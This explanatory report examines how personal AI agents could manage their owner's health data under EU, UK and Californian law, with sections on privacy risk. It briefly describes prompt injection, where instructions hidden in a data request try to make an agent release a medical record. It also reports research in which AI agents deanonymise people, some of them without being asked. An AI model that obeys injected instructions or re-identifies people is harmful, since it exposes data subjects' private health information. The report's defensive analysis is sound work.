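Two data protection authorities have published detailed views on agentic AI, meaning AI that plans and acts with limited supervision. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in *Data protection and privacy risks*, rejects the idea that agents are legal entities and holds organisations responsible for how they use personal data. It expects explicit consent for sensitive data to be difficult unless people have a genuine choice, for instance because the service also works without that data. Complex data flows also make it harder to explain what will happen to the data and to remove it after someone withdraws. The ICO doubts that the public can maintain an agent's rules without help, so it expects suppliers to build in good governance before they sell.

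Guidance published in February 2026 by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, treats an agent as a technical means of handling data, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Legal responsibility stays with the organisation that deploys the agent and decides what it is for.

The AEPD's most useful test for a builder is the "rule of 2", which Freshfields' *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* describes. Without human oversight, an agent should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action. An agent that answers request A alone combines them, because it reads a document from a stranger, has access to a medical record and grants access to that record. A dishonest applicant could hide instructions in the request for the agent to release everything, an attack called prompt injection.

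Dividing the work between two programs can reduce the danger. The first, with no access to the record, could turn the request into a fixed form, and a second, simpler program could compare the form with the owner's instruction. The first program could still fill in the form wrongly, so a human check before release remains the safest way to follow the rule. Freshfields adds that irreversible actions need particular attention, and releasing data that the recipient can copy is irreversible.

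Both authorities mainly address organisations that use agents to handle other people's data. They make it fairly clear who is responsible if a supplier's agent mishandles the owner's record. They leave open whether a university may treat agreement from the owner's own agent as the owner's consent. Responsibility for an agent that the owner runs at home is also uncertain, because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity.

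### When silence means yes

In an opt-out system, an agent that does nothing has in effect agreed. England has a national opt-out for health data, and the EU is building a much larger system, the European Health Data Space, under *Regulation (EU) 2025/327*.

The rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029. Hospitals, makers of health apps and other holders of health data will have to supply it when a national health data access body issues a researcher a permit. The researcher will work on data without names in a secure processing environment. Countries will no longer be able to require patients' consent for this, though they may add safeguards for genetic data, wellness apps and biobanks. The rules will cover records, prescriptions and readings from medical devices from the start, and genetic and clinical-trial data from March 2031.

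This greatly reduces what an agent can protect by guarding a personal data store. The university in request A could apply for a permit and obtain copies of the prescriptions from the doctor's system, and perhaps of the glucose readings from the sensor's manufacturer, without contacting the agent. To prevent that, the owner has to opt out under Article 71.

### Article 71 in detail

The owner may opt out at any time without giving a reason, and may reverse the decision later. *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could work in practice. The guideline is not binding and comes from TEHDAS2, a joint project of EU countries to prepare for the new system.

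An opt-out applies only to permits that the access body approves afterwards, so researchers who already have a permit can keep using the data. (The guideline's tables attribute this rule to Article 71(6), but it is in 71(3).) A permit can last ten years, with one extension of up to ten more. Misek and colleagues treat an opt-out as effective once the national system has recorded it, so an agent should file early and keep the confirmation. They suggest that countries open the opt-out perhaps a month before they accept the first applications.

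If an owner opts out and then opts back in five years later, future permits can also cover the data that doctors recorded during those five years, which the owner might not expect.

Each country decides whether people can opt out of only part of the system, for example by type of data, purpose or holder. The owner in our example would gladly share their glucose readings but withhold data about their antidepressants. If their country offers only a full opt-out, they have to share both or neither, and the agent has nobody to negotiate with.

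An opt-out also applies only in the country where it is made. An owner who lives in Belgium and once had hospital treatment in France would need to opt out in both countries. Software could help a lot by tracking where records exist and which opt-outs are missing.

Countries may pass laws that override the opt-out, under conditions that all have to be met:

- The applicant has public-health tasks or acts for a public authority.
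- It needs the data for public health, policymaking, official statistics or research of important public interest.
- It cannot get the data in time by other effective means.
- It justifies the exception as national law requires.

The health agency in request B could qualify, but the route would probably be too slow. Even under the accelerated procedure, the access body has two months to decide and, once it receives the data from the holders, up to two more months to provide it. Most phone location data is also outside the system. Separate national laws on outbreaks and laws on disease registries still apply, and an Article 71 opt-out does not affect them. The opt-out also does not cover data that is already anonymous.

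An agent also has to pick the right legal tool. Misek and colleagues expect people to express general wishes, such as not wanting their data used for anything beyond their care. That could mean the Article 71 opt-out or the GDPR's right to object, which usually requires people to give reasons related to their own situation. Some countries may also offer an opt-out from sharing records for care. An agent that chose that one by mistake could prevent a doctor in another hospital from seeing that its owner has type 1 diabetes.

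It is not clear that an agent may file the opt-out. The European Union regulation lets people authorise a proxy to access their records, but the proxy must be another human and the provision concerns care, not research. The guideline leaves the rules on parents and guardians to national law. It also suggests letting people record advance directives in case they later lose legal capacity, which is close to a standing instruction, but it does not set out how a capable adult could appoint a delegate.

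The guideline suggests that opt-out portals provide information in a form that "emerging AI-based agents" can read. Being able to read a portal doesn't enable an agent to log in as the owner, so where a portal requires a personal electronic identity, the agent may have to prepare the form and leave the last step to the owner.

### Whether a no is easier to delegate

An owner can opt out under Article 71 without giving a reason and can reverse that choice, so opting out seems safer to delegate than consenting. California is a good place to test this idea because its consumer privacy law gives agents a formal role.

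Californians can use an authorised agent to opt out of businesses selling or sharing their data. The agent must be a person or a business, so the company behind an app can be one but the app itself cannot. A business that receives a request may ask the agent for the consumer's signed permission. For requests to see or delete data, it may also ask the consumer to confirm that permission, but it may not do this for opt-outs. In 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly for demanding this confirmation for opt-outs.

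Permission Slip, an app from the non-profit Consumer Reports, uses these rules. It shows what kinds of data a company collects, and the user can tap to have Consumer Reports tell the company to stop selling their data or to delete it. The user chooses the company and the request, so the agent does not have to guess what the user wants.

Browser signals let a user make one refusal that applies to thousands of companies they have never heard of. Global Privacy Control is a setting that sends each website a request not to sell or share the visitor's data, and businesses covered by the Californian law must obey it. From 1 January 2027, the state will require browsers to offer a setting of this kind.

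California has made consent much harder to delegate. Its definition of consent resembles the GDPR's and lists the consumer, a legal guardian, a conservator or someone with power of attorney as able to give it, but not an ordinary authorised agent. A consumer who has opted out and wants to opt back in must make the request and then confirm it separately.

So refusal is easier to delegate in California, but it still has to come from the consumer. The law calls for signals that represent what the consumer intends, not defaults that presume it. It applies to for-profit businesses, so it would not help with a public university or a health agency. If a popular agent opted everyone out by default, research pools would lose many people who would have been happy to contribute, and those who remained might not be typical of patients in general.

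### Consent signals in the Digital Omnibus

Article 88b of the Digital Omnibus, as the Commission proposed it, would have required websites and apps to accept machine-readable signals that give or refuse consent, and browsers to provide a way to send them. A signal that gave consent would still have had to meet the GDPR's conditions. The article was about cookies and other data on people's devices, so it would not have covered hospital records, but it would have written into EU law that a person can consent through software.

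Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, reported that member states wanted to delete the article after intensive lobbying. Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*, dates its removal from the Council's draft to 18 June. The 19 groups want it back, with signals that are binding for each organisation and each purpose. That level of detail would matter because a single yes covering every organisation and purpose could not be specific consent.

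The Council, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position puts no obligation on browsers (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Websites would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), whereas the Commission had proposed six months. The Council's text would also let organisations develop AI with personal data on the basis of their "legitimate interests", which do not require consent, so an agent that only refused consent would not stop that use.

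None of this is law yet. Cornelißen cites a report that Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, after which it can negotiate with the Council and the Commission. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in early October. Parliament could try to restore the signals, but anyone building an agent now should not count on them.

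### What to leave to the owner

The law on personal AI agents is unsettled, so this table follows a cautious reading of the EU rules and uses California's rules for opt-outs from data sales.

| Authority | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Alone | Read a request and check it for missing facts; find sensitive items such as the antidepressants; hold the data back while it asks the owner; propose narrower terms; track permits, deadlines and missing opt-outs |
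| On a recorded instruction | Share named types of health data with named recipients for a defined area of research; turn down kinds of request that the owner has ruled out; withdraw a consent when a condition fails; send an opt-out where the law and the portal accept one from a delegate |
| Only with the owner's answer | Agree to anything the instruction does not clearly cover; agree when the only evidence is a prediction; accept a new recipient or purpose; reverse an opt-out; restrict the records that doctors use for care |

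## Reading the request and checking the pool

Whoever wants the data also writes the request for it. Request A promises university researchers, a diabetes study and a secure processing environment. All of this may be true, but the agent has only the sender's word for it, and should treat each promise as an unverified claim until evidence from somewhere else supports it. (A request may also contain hidden instructions that try to manipulate the agent.)

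### Nine checks

The agent should start with the sender's identity, because a promise to delete data is worth nothing if nobody knows who made it.

| Check | Evidence that satisfies it | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | A signature that ties the request to the university, and the university's confirmation that the project lead works there | A name, a logo or an email address |
| Which data | A list of items and dates, with a reason for each | "Relevant health records" |
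| For what purpose | A study plan, and an ethics approval that covers this study | "Diabetes research" |
| Where the analysis runs | A current accreditation from an outside body that has examined how files leave the environment | The sender's description of its own security |
| Who else gets access | Named partners and contractors, and a contract that stops them passing the data on | "Trusted partners" |
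| How long they keep the data | An end date, and deletion that somebody can audit | A promise to delete |
| What withdrawal achieves | A statement of what stops, what they delete and what they cannot undo | "You can withdraw at any time" |
| Who profits | The study's funders, any fees for access, and who will own patents or products | "We are a non-profit" |
| What happens if the holder is sold | A term that ends the permission, or requires new consent, when control changes | A privacy policy that the buyer can rewrite |

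A WebID proves only that the sender controls a particular web address, and anyone can register an address that resembles a university's. The agent should therefore look up the university's real address in an official register.

For the second check, the agent asks why the study needs each item. According to the recitals of the European Union regulation on health data, data on specific medication can reveal other sensitive issues, as the antidepressants in request A would. The researchers may still have a good reason to want them. Steroids raise blood sugar and some antidepressants can affect it too, so researchers studying glucose control could be misled if they saw only a list of diabetes drugs. The agent should look more favourably on a request that explains this than on one for every prescription because that file is the easiest to export.

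A researcher could truthfully cite an ethics approval even though no research ethics committee had considered that particular study. For example, according to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data*, UK Biobank itself grants researchers access under a wider approval it already holds, though its own advisers do look at applications.

Request B passes the identity check because a health agency is easy to verify. But its 90-day limit applies only to collection, so the agency could keep the data for years afterwards. The request also includes no terms on police access to the locations. The best evidence on both points is the law under which the agency collects the data, because that law binds the agency regardless of what is in the request.

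When evidence is missing, the agent can write back and ask for it. This works for one agent, but a university that received ten thousand separate questionnaires would probably stop recruiting through agents. Everyone would have less work if a competent outside body checked the pool once and published the result.

### The Five Safes

Secure research environments in Britain usually organise these checks under the Five Safes, a framework that grew out of a four-part model from the Office for National Statistics in 2003. It asks five questions:

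- **Safe projects:** is this an appropriate use of the data?
- **Safe people:** can the researchers be trusted to follow the rules?
- **Safe data:** how much could the data reveal about any one person?
- **Safe settings:** does the place where researchers work prevent unauthorised use?
- **Safe outputs:** could anything that leaves the environment reveal something about a person?

The answers are a matter of degree, and strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Ten years of detailed glucose readings may be acceptable to share inside a locked-down environment but not as a download. The framework doesn't cover withdrawal, profit or the sale of the organization that holds the data, so an agent also needs the rest of the checklist.

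An organisation can also claim all five while doing little about some of them. In its oversight committee's report, UK Biobank (2026) lists measures under each heading. For safe settings, it gave researchers data under a contract with strict security requirements, and for safe outputs, it reviewed their publications. But a contract does not physically stop anyone from copying a file, and reviewing publications does not catch a file that somebody downloads and never publishes.

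A month before participants' data was for sale online, the campaign group medConfidential had noticed part of the problem. Its *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (March 2026) observed that the biobank seemed to run its platform without checking outputs, and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes.

### How UK Biobank data reached a marketplace

When they joined, UK Biobank's volunteers agreed that researchers around the world, in universities or industry, could use their data for health research in the public interest. From 2012, approved researchers could download records stripped of names and other direct identifiers. Their institutions signed a contract not to share the data and to delete it when the project ended, normally after three years.

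In mid-2024 the biobank moved most work onto its Research Analysis Platform, a controlled environment hosted in the UK. The platform blocked downloads of the files the biobank supplied, but researchers could still take out their own results, which they needed for publication. No system checked whether a file exported as results contained participants' records.

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned the biobank that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants. In *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, Murray (2026) reported for the British government that at least one of the three seemed to cover all 500,000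 volunteers.

UK Biobank traced the listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. At the Second Xiangya Hospital, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login. At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. The third case is still unclear, because a screenshot in the listing matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset that the hospital obtained from the seller had been supplied to a different project in Shanghai. The biobank believes that in all three cases people altered the data and then exported it from the platform.

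Alibaba removed the listings, and the biobank believes that nobody bought data through them. But a contractor working for the biobank obtained real participant records linked to one listing, so at least one seller had real data. Much of the remaining information comes from the hospitals' own accounts, which the biobank could not verify. The biobank's internet monitoring had missed every listing, and the independent expert who reviewed the incident thought the biobank might never have found out without the tip-off.

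The older downloads may be a bigger problem. About 1,500 institutions had been allowed to take copies before the 2024 change, and about 700 had failed to confirm that they had deleted theirs. *The Guardian* reported in March 2026 that some researchers had also accidentally posted participant data when they published their code.

Suppose an agent had assessed UK Biobank that month. It would have found real hospitals, approved projects, records without names and a controlled platform. Asking who checks the files that leave the platform, and how many past recipients have proved that they deleted their copies, would have exposed the weaknesses. The answer to the first question was available, at least from critics, but the biobank did not publish the number of unconfirmed deletions until June, after the damage.

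Participants could still withdraw, but this couldn't remove their data from the exported copies. By 22 May the biobank had confirmed 158 withdrawals among the roughly 425,000 people it could contact. Many had received the letter or email only a few weeks earlier, so the small number of withdrawals doesn't show that the others were content.

The biobank closed the platform on 23 April. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, planned to reopen it in phases from September, at first with no downloads, then with staff checking results by hand, and with automated checks by early 2027. The reopening was delayed, and by 22 October an outside security firm had cleared the platform, but the government and the bodies that control the health data had not yet approved its return, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a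 notice for a meeting on 16 December, refers to a staged reopening.

Output checks are expensive. UK Biobank estimated that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. The checks also have to cover AI models, because a model trained on participants' records might later reproduce some of those records. If an agent insists on output checks, a small university may be unable to afford them alone, which is a good reason for researchers to share a few well-run environments.

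### What a permit or an accreditation adds

A permit replaces the researchers' description of their project with the decision of a body that has examined it. Under the European Health Data Space, the national access body will have to state in each permit:

- which data it covers, in what format and from which sources, and whether pseudonyms replace the names;
- a detailed description of the purpose;
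- who may use the data, including the lead researcher;
- how long the permit lasts;
- the technical features and tools of the secure processing environment;
- the fees and any special conditions;
- whether an exception to the Article 71 opt-out applied, and why.

The regulation also lets researchers take only anonymous results out of the environment, and requires the data there to be deleted within six months of the permit's expiry. Access bodies must publish information about the permits they issue, so an agent could look up request A's permit on the access body's website, check that it is still valid, and compare it with the request line by line. If the permit covers glucose readings and diabetes drugs but the request is for all prescriptions, the agent can find the discrepancy without judging the science.

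A digital signature on the permit would make this quicker by showing that the access body issued it and that nobody has changed it since. But a permit for hospital records does not oblige the owner to open their personal data store, because the regulation exempts individuals from the duty to supply data. The agent should treat the permit as good evidence about the project and still decide whether the owner would want to join.

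Permits of this kind will not exist until the rules apply in 2029. Until then, and outside the EU, accreditation can settle part of the checklist. Jefferson and Smith (2026), in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, argue that accrediting secure data environments would ensure consistent standards. UK Biobank's platform did not have NHS England's accreditation, and the biobank expects to be ready for assessment only by the end of 2027. An agent should look at an accreditation's scope and date, since a certificate for encrypted storage does not show whether outputs are checked.

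Neither document shows how people behave afterwards. The Chinese projects had genuine approvals, but colleagues still shared a login. UK Biobank also required every institution to declare each year that it was following the contract. That declaration is another claim by the recipient rather than evidence from the pool, so the agent should find out whether anyone audited it.

### When the holder is sold

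Even a recipient that keeps its promises can run out of money. 23andMe sold saliva tests for ancestry and genetic health risks, and customers could also agree to let the company use their data for research. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Bloomberg Government's *DNA Data of 15 Million People Up for Sale After 23andMe Demise* (2025) reported that the assets for auction included the genetic data of more than 15 million customers.

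In its privacy statement, the company had promised not to share customers' data with insurers or employers without consent, and to let customers delete their data at any time. It had also warned that it might sell or transfer personal data in a bankruptcy, and said that the statement would still apply to the data afterwards. So the sale did not break the promise, although customers who had read only the reassuring parts could reasonably have felt that it did.

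The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with $256 million and pledged to honour the privacy policies. According to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025), more than two dozen states sued to stop the sale because they considered genetic information unlike the property usually sold in a bankruptcy. The bidding reopened, and TTAM Research Institute won with $305 million. Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, had set up this non-profit in May. The court approved the sale on 27 June, and TTAM completed it on 14 July.

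The *23andMe consumer advisory* from the Utah Attorney General's Office sets out the conditions. The data stays under the same privacy policies, customers can permanently delete it at any time, and state regulators can verify that the company honours their requests. The last condition is better than a promise alone, but customers have it because the states intervened.

Nearly 2 million customers asked 23andMe to delete their data after it filed for bankruptcy, its interim chief executive told a House committee. The share in the title of Gadget Review's *15% of 23andMe Customers Delete Their DNA Data After Bankruptcy Drama* implies a base of about 13 million, so the company was probably not counting all of the 15 million customers in its court papers. Nobody can tell from these figures how many of the others trusted the buyer and how many never heard about the sale.

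A personal data agent could have helped here by keeping a list of who held its owner's data and alerting the owner on the day of the filing. It should not have deleted the data unless the owner had told it to, because deletion is permanent and some owners would have been glad to see a research non-profit take over. Where the holder allows it, suspending research use until the owner answers would protect both the owners who want their data deleted and those who don't.

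### Writing the request for software

An agent can check a request much faster if the terms are in a standard format. The Data Use Ontology (DUO), from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), is a list of codes for the permitted uses of research data. A pool might label a dataset "disease-specific research", add the code for type 1 diabetes, and attach conditions such as "not-for-profit use only" or "ethics approval required". If researchers describe their study with the same codes, software can find a mismatch immediately.

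The Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a W3C community group maintains, covers more ground. It provides standard names for purposes, kinds of personal data, recipients, safeguards and legal grounds. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a full W3C standard, can combine such names into a policy. Request A might look like this in ODRL, with the values in plain words:

| ODRL element | Request A | What the format cannot express or establish |
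|---|---|---|
| Assignee (who receives permission) | The university | Who is actually using the login |
| Target | Ten years of glucose readings and prescriptions | That some prescriptions reveal treatment for depression |
| Action | Read | Whether "results" will contain the owner's records |
| Purpose constraint | Diabetes research | That this purpose is too broad |
| Location constraint | The named secure processing environment | Whether anyone there checks outputs |
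| Date constraint | Until 31 December 2027 | Whether the study needs that long |
| Prohibition | Distribute to others | Whether a contractor counts as "others" |
| Duty | Delete at the end | Whether deletion happened |

Unlike W3C's draft format for access requests, ODRL can record where the analysis runs, but the purpose is the most troublesome entry. "Diabetes research" is valid ODRL, and a program would match it to an owner's instruction to support diabetes studies. But it would also cover a drug company's study of how much patients will pay for insulin. A DUO code narrows the disease but does not describe the study, and the researchers choose the code themselves, so the agent still has to read the study plan or rely on somebody who has.

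A term in ODRL could also end the permission when the recipient is sold, because ODRL constraints can refer to events. Software would need a reliable way to detect the sale.

In all these formats, the organisation usually writes the terms and the person accepts or refuses them. Under IEEE 7012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the individual's software instead proposes terms from a public list that an independent organisation keeps. The recipient agrees or declines, and both sides store identical records of the agreement. The owner could propose "research only, no onward sharing, ends if you are sold" before request A arrives.

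This suits an agent well, because the owner has settled the terms in advance and the agent only has to present them. However, a study with ten thousand participants cannot follow a different contract for each one. A short public list of standard terms solves that problem but is less precise, so an owner who wants to leave out two antidepressants may not find a term for it. The agent can then keep the standard terms and offer a smaller set of data.

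## Estimating the privacy risk to the owner and to others

Even a pool that passes every check leaves some risk, and the agent needs at least a rough idea of how much. Someone could recognise the owner in the data, or learn about the owner from a study's results without finding their record. The owner's data could also expose other people, such as a sister who shares about half their DNA or a partner who lives at the same address. The agent should estimate these risks separately, because a measure that reduces one may not reduce another. For instance, removing names makes the owner harder to recognise but doesn't change what an insurer can learn from published results.

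### Recognising someone without a name

In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, found the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in a dataset that contained no names. The dataset gave each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code (the US postcode). Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, for $20, and it gave the same details with each voter's name. Six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and of those three, only Weld lived in his ZIP code.

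Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, explains why such a search can work. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birth dates allow 365,000 combinations, and the list had only 54,805 voters, so many voters shared their combination with no one else. From 1990 census data, Sweeney calculated that sex, ZIP code and birth date probably single out 87% of Americans. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got 63% from the 2000 census. According to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*, Sweeney's figure falls to 53% if the data gives the town instead of the ZIP code, and to 18% if it gives only the county.

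Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, objects that the voter list covered only about 55% of Cambridge's population, so someone using it could not have ruled out an unregistered man with Weld's birth date in the same ZIP code. Barth-Jones puts the chance that Weld was the only man in the ZIP code with that birth date at 62%. On this account, the match was certain only because Weld had collapsed in public and newspapers had reported his hospital visit.

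Companies that release partial datasets often argue that a record matching one person might belong to somebody else. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) tested this argument in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*. They built a statistical model that learns from a sample how attributes are correlated, then estimates how likely one person's combination is to be unique in the population. They tried it on 210 populations taken from census and survey data. After training on 1% of the US records, the model was wrong in about 5% of the cases where it rated someone more than 95% likely to be unique.

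The model gives a 58% chance that Weld's details were unique, close to Barth-Jones's figure. But it gives a 77% chance that Sweeney's match was correct, because even if two men shared those details, a guess between them would be right half the time. If the records had included Weld's number of children (five), the chance would have been 99.8%. With 15 demographic attributes, a match would be correct for 99.98% of Americans.

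An attacker would need to know those 15 attributes, however, and being unique is not the same as being found. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, looked at 14 attacks that had actually identified people. The attackers identified 26% of records on average, but most of the studies were small, and only two used data that met a recognised standard for removing identifiers. One of those two involved health data, and its success rate was 0.013%, or about 1 in 7,700. (El Emam founded Privacy Analytics, a company that sells de-identification software, which the authors disclosed in a 2015 correction.)

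The usual US standard, HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule, requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, full dates and at least the last two digits of the ZIP code. Even when data meets this standard, attackers who already know something about a patient succeed at rates much higher than 1 in 7,700. *Risks to Patient Privacy* matched people in local news stories to hospital records in two states. It found unique matches for 28.3% of them in Maine and 34% in Vermont. After Safe Harbor was applied, the figures fell to 3.2% and 10.6%. *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* (Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues, 2017) used separate teams to attack data from an environmental health study and to score the results. The attackers did not know participants' names or addresses, but they correctly identified about 25% of the records in one subset.

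The glucose readings in request A are certainly unique, since a sensor that takes one every five minutes produces about a million in ten years. But a stranger would have nothing to compare them with unless they also obtained a copy from the sensor's manufacturer. It would be easier to identify the owner from the prescriptions. A former partner who remembers the month when the owner started on antidepressants could search the data for it. Leaving out those prescriptions would remove that clue, and the researchers could disguise the rest by choosing a random number of days for each person and shifting all of that person's dates by it.

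### What language models change

Matching records to people used to take skill and patience, and most people were protected because they were not worth the trouble. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent descriptions of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, without names or links. The agent searched the web and correctly named 67% of them, for $1 to $4 each. When it gave a name, it was right nine times out of ten. The users had all publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, so they were probably easier to find than someone who wanted to hide.

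Forum posts often mention jobs, home towns and opinions, which a glucose file doesn't contain. The experiment by Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, is more like request A. They gave AI agents two of a person's film ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered, and asked them to find that person among 1,000 anonymous Netflix users. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for a method that experts had designed for this task. With eight ratings, both models and the expert-designed method succeeded at least 97% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, so these rates are more likely to be too low than too high for current models.

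Ko and colleagues also found that agents sometimes name people when nobody has asked them to. In one test, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases while doing an ordinary analysis. An honest researcher who uses an AI assistant inside a secure processing environment could therefore accidentally find out who the owner is.

Doctors' notes are riskier to share than numbers. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, used software to remove identifiers from the notes of 170,283 patients at a New York hospital. They trained a small language model to guess facts such as each patient's sex, neighbourhood and type of insurance, then picked a patient at random from those who matched the guesses. At best, this found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the rate for guessing the most common answers. The test may overstate the risk because it assumed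 the attacker had a complete list of patients, but it may also understate it because the attacker had only a small model and no other information.

Masking names in text does not help much. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote artificial interviews from public facts about real people. They masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that AI agents could identify, and at least one agent still identified the person in 85.3% of them. That rate applies to people with a lot of information online. Among 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, they verified 43 matches (3.4%).

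The agent should treat free text as identifying even if it contains no names, and leave it out unless the study needs it. It should also assume that if records leak, someone will have the means to try to match every record to a person, not only the records of prominent people such as governors.

### What differential privacy promises

All these results depend on what an attacker knows. Differential privacy avoids the problem by limiting how much any one person's data can affect what a study publishes, whatever else the attacker knows. The usual method is to add random noise to the study's results.

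A calculation M is ε-differentially private if, for any two pools D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

Here D could be the pool with the owner's data and D′ the same pool without it. The formula also holds with the two swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. Suppose a study publishes how many participants take antidepressants. To achieve ε = 1, it can add noise that moves the count by about 1 on average, and for ε = 0.1, by about 10. A reader of the result can't be confident whether the owner is in the count.

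This gives the owner a ceiling on the risk from taking part. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the owner's life insurer will learn about the depression and raise the premium even if the owner stays out of the study. If the study's results could affect that chance, taking part can multiply it by at most e^ε:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible chance if the owner takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.1% |
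| 1 | 2.718 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.389 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 148.4 | No useful limit |

At ε = 5, the formula limits the chance of harm to 148%, which is no limit at all because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Applying the formula to the chance that the harm does not happen lowers the limit only to 99.3%. Both figures are upper limits, so the real increase may be far smaller.

An agent has to check carefully what a differential privacy guarantee covers. The guarantee applies to the published results, but researchers inside the environment may still see the records. It must also protect all of a person's data, because a guarantee that protects only a single glucose reading is worth very little to someone who contributes a million of them. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that a lack of standards makes claims hard to compare, and that a vendor may promise that nobody can ever be re-identified.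 Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) aim to help organisations judge such claims.

### Keeping a running total

Each new result about the owner gives an attacker a little more to work with. As Wood, Altman and colleagues (2020), in *Differential Privacy*, explain, risk accumulates over several analyses, which is why pools set a privacy budget. In the simplest calculation, the values of ε add up. Two studies at ε = 0.5 make a total of 1, which turns the owner's 1% into at most 2.7%. Ten such studies make 5, and the ceiling has gone. (More advanced methods can prove a somewhat lower total when there are many analyses.)

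Releases at regular intervals use up the privacy budget quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *PETs Use Case Differential Privacy for End of Life Data* (2025) describes an insurer that keeps private "snapshots" of its customers' statistics, and notes that the interval between snapshots affects the choice of ε. If the agency behind request B published daily statistics at ε = 0.1, the total ε after 90 days would be 9. Keeping the total at 1 would limit each day's release to about 0.011, and the noise might then hide the outbreak in a small town.

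A pool's operator can track its own releases but can't see what the owner has given to other pools, so the agent has to keep the total privacy loss. For each contribution, it should record the pool, the ε, and whether the guarantee covers the whole person. Withdrawing from a study stops it from adding to the total but doesn't reduce the total, because the published results remain. Studies without differential privacy, such as the one in request A, belong on a separate list of contributions with no known limit on privacy loss and should not be counted as zero.

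### What a study reveals about people who never joined

Nissim and Wood (2017) use the example of Gertrude, who is 65 and has a $100,000 life insurance policy. She is considering joining a medical study but worries that it could raise her premium. This could happen in two ways. The insurer might learn something specific to Gertrude, a risk that differential privacy limits. Or the study might find that people like Gertrude die younger, and the insurer could then charge all of them more, including those who refused to take part.

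The same applies to request A. Suppose the study finds that people with type 1 diabetes who take a particular antidepressant have more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. An insurer that already knows the owner's prescriptions could use this finding against the owner. Doctors could use the same finding to prevent those episodes, so hiding it would defeat the purpose of the study.

If the study will go ahead anyway, the owner's refusal prevents almost none of this harm, so the agent should not count the harm among the risks of contributing. An owner may still refuse because they don't want to help produce such a finding. The agent should present that to the owner as an objection to the study, not as a privacy risk.

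### When other people's sharing weakens a refusal

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets for personal data. *Too Much Data* models a platform that uses data from all its users to estimate something about each of them. When one user shares, the platform also learns about others.

As an invented example, suppose the owner would lose 100 if a company worked out that they had been depressed. If nobody similar shares their data, refusing to share prevents the whole loss. But if other people's data already lets the company make a good guess, which does 80 of the damage, refusing prevents only the remaining 20, so the owner would sensibly accept a payment of 25. If everyone reasons this way, each person loses 100 and receives 25, and all of them would have been better off if nobody had shared.

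Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, show that this effect lowers the price of data and leads to too much sharing. A low price is therefore poor evidence that people don't value their privacy. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem, and under some conditions people would be better off with no data market. Choi, Jeon and Kim (2019), in *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities*, reach a similar result for a monopoly that needs its customers' consent, even when those customers fully understand the consequences. Better information would not help them, because each customer already makes the best choice given what the others do. Requiring explicit consent may not help either if the company can offer a discount to customers who agree.

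Only part of this applies to research pools. Many pools pay nothing, so there is no price to lower, but an agent that tells its owner "your data adds little to what they already know" is making the same calculation. A platform profits from knowing about each individual, whereas the researchers behind request A want to know about diabetes. If the researchers follow the rules of a secure environment, the records should not help anyone target the owner, although companies can still act on the published findings.

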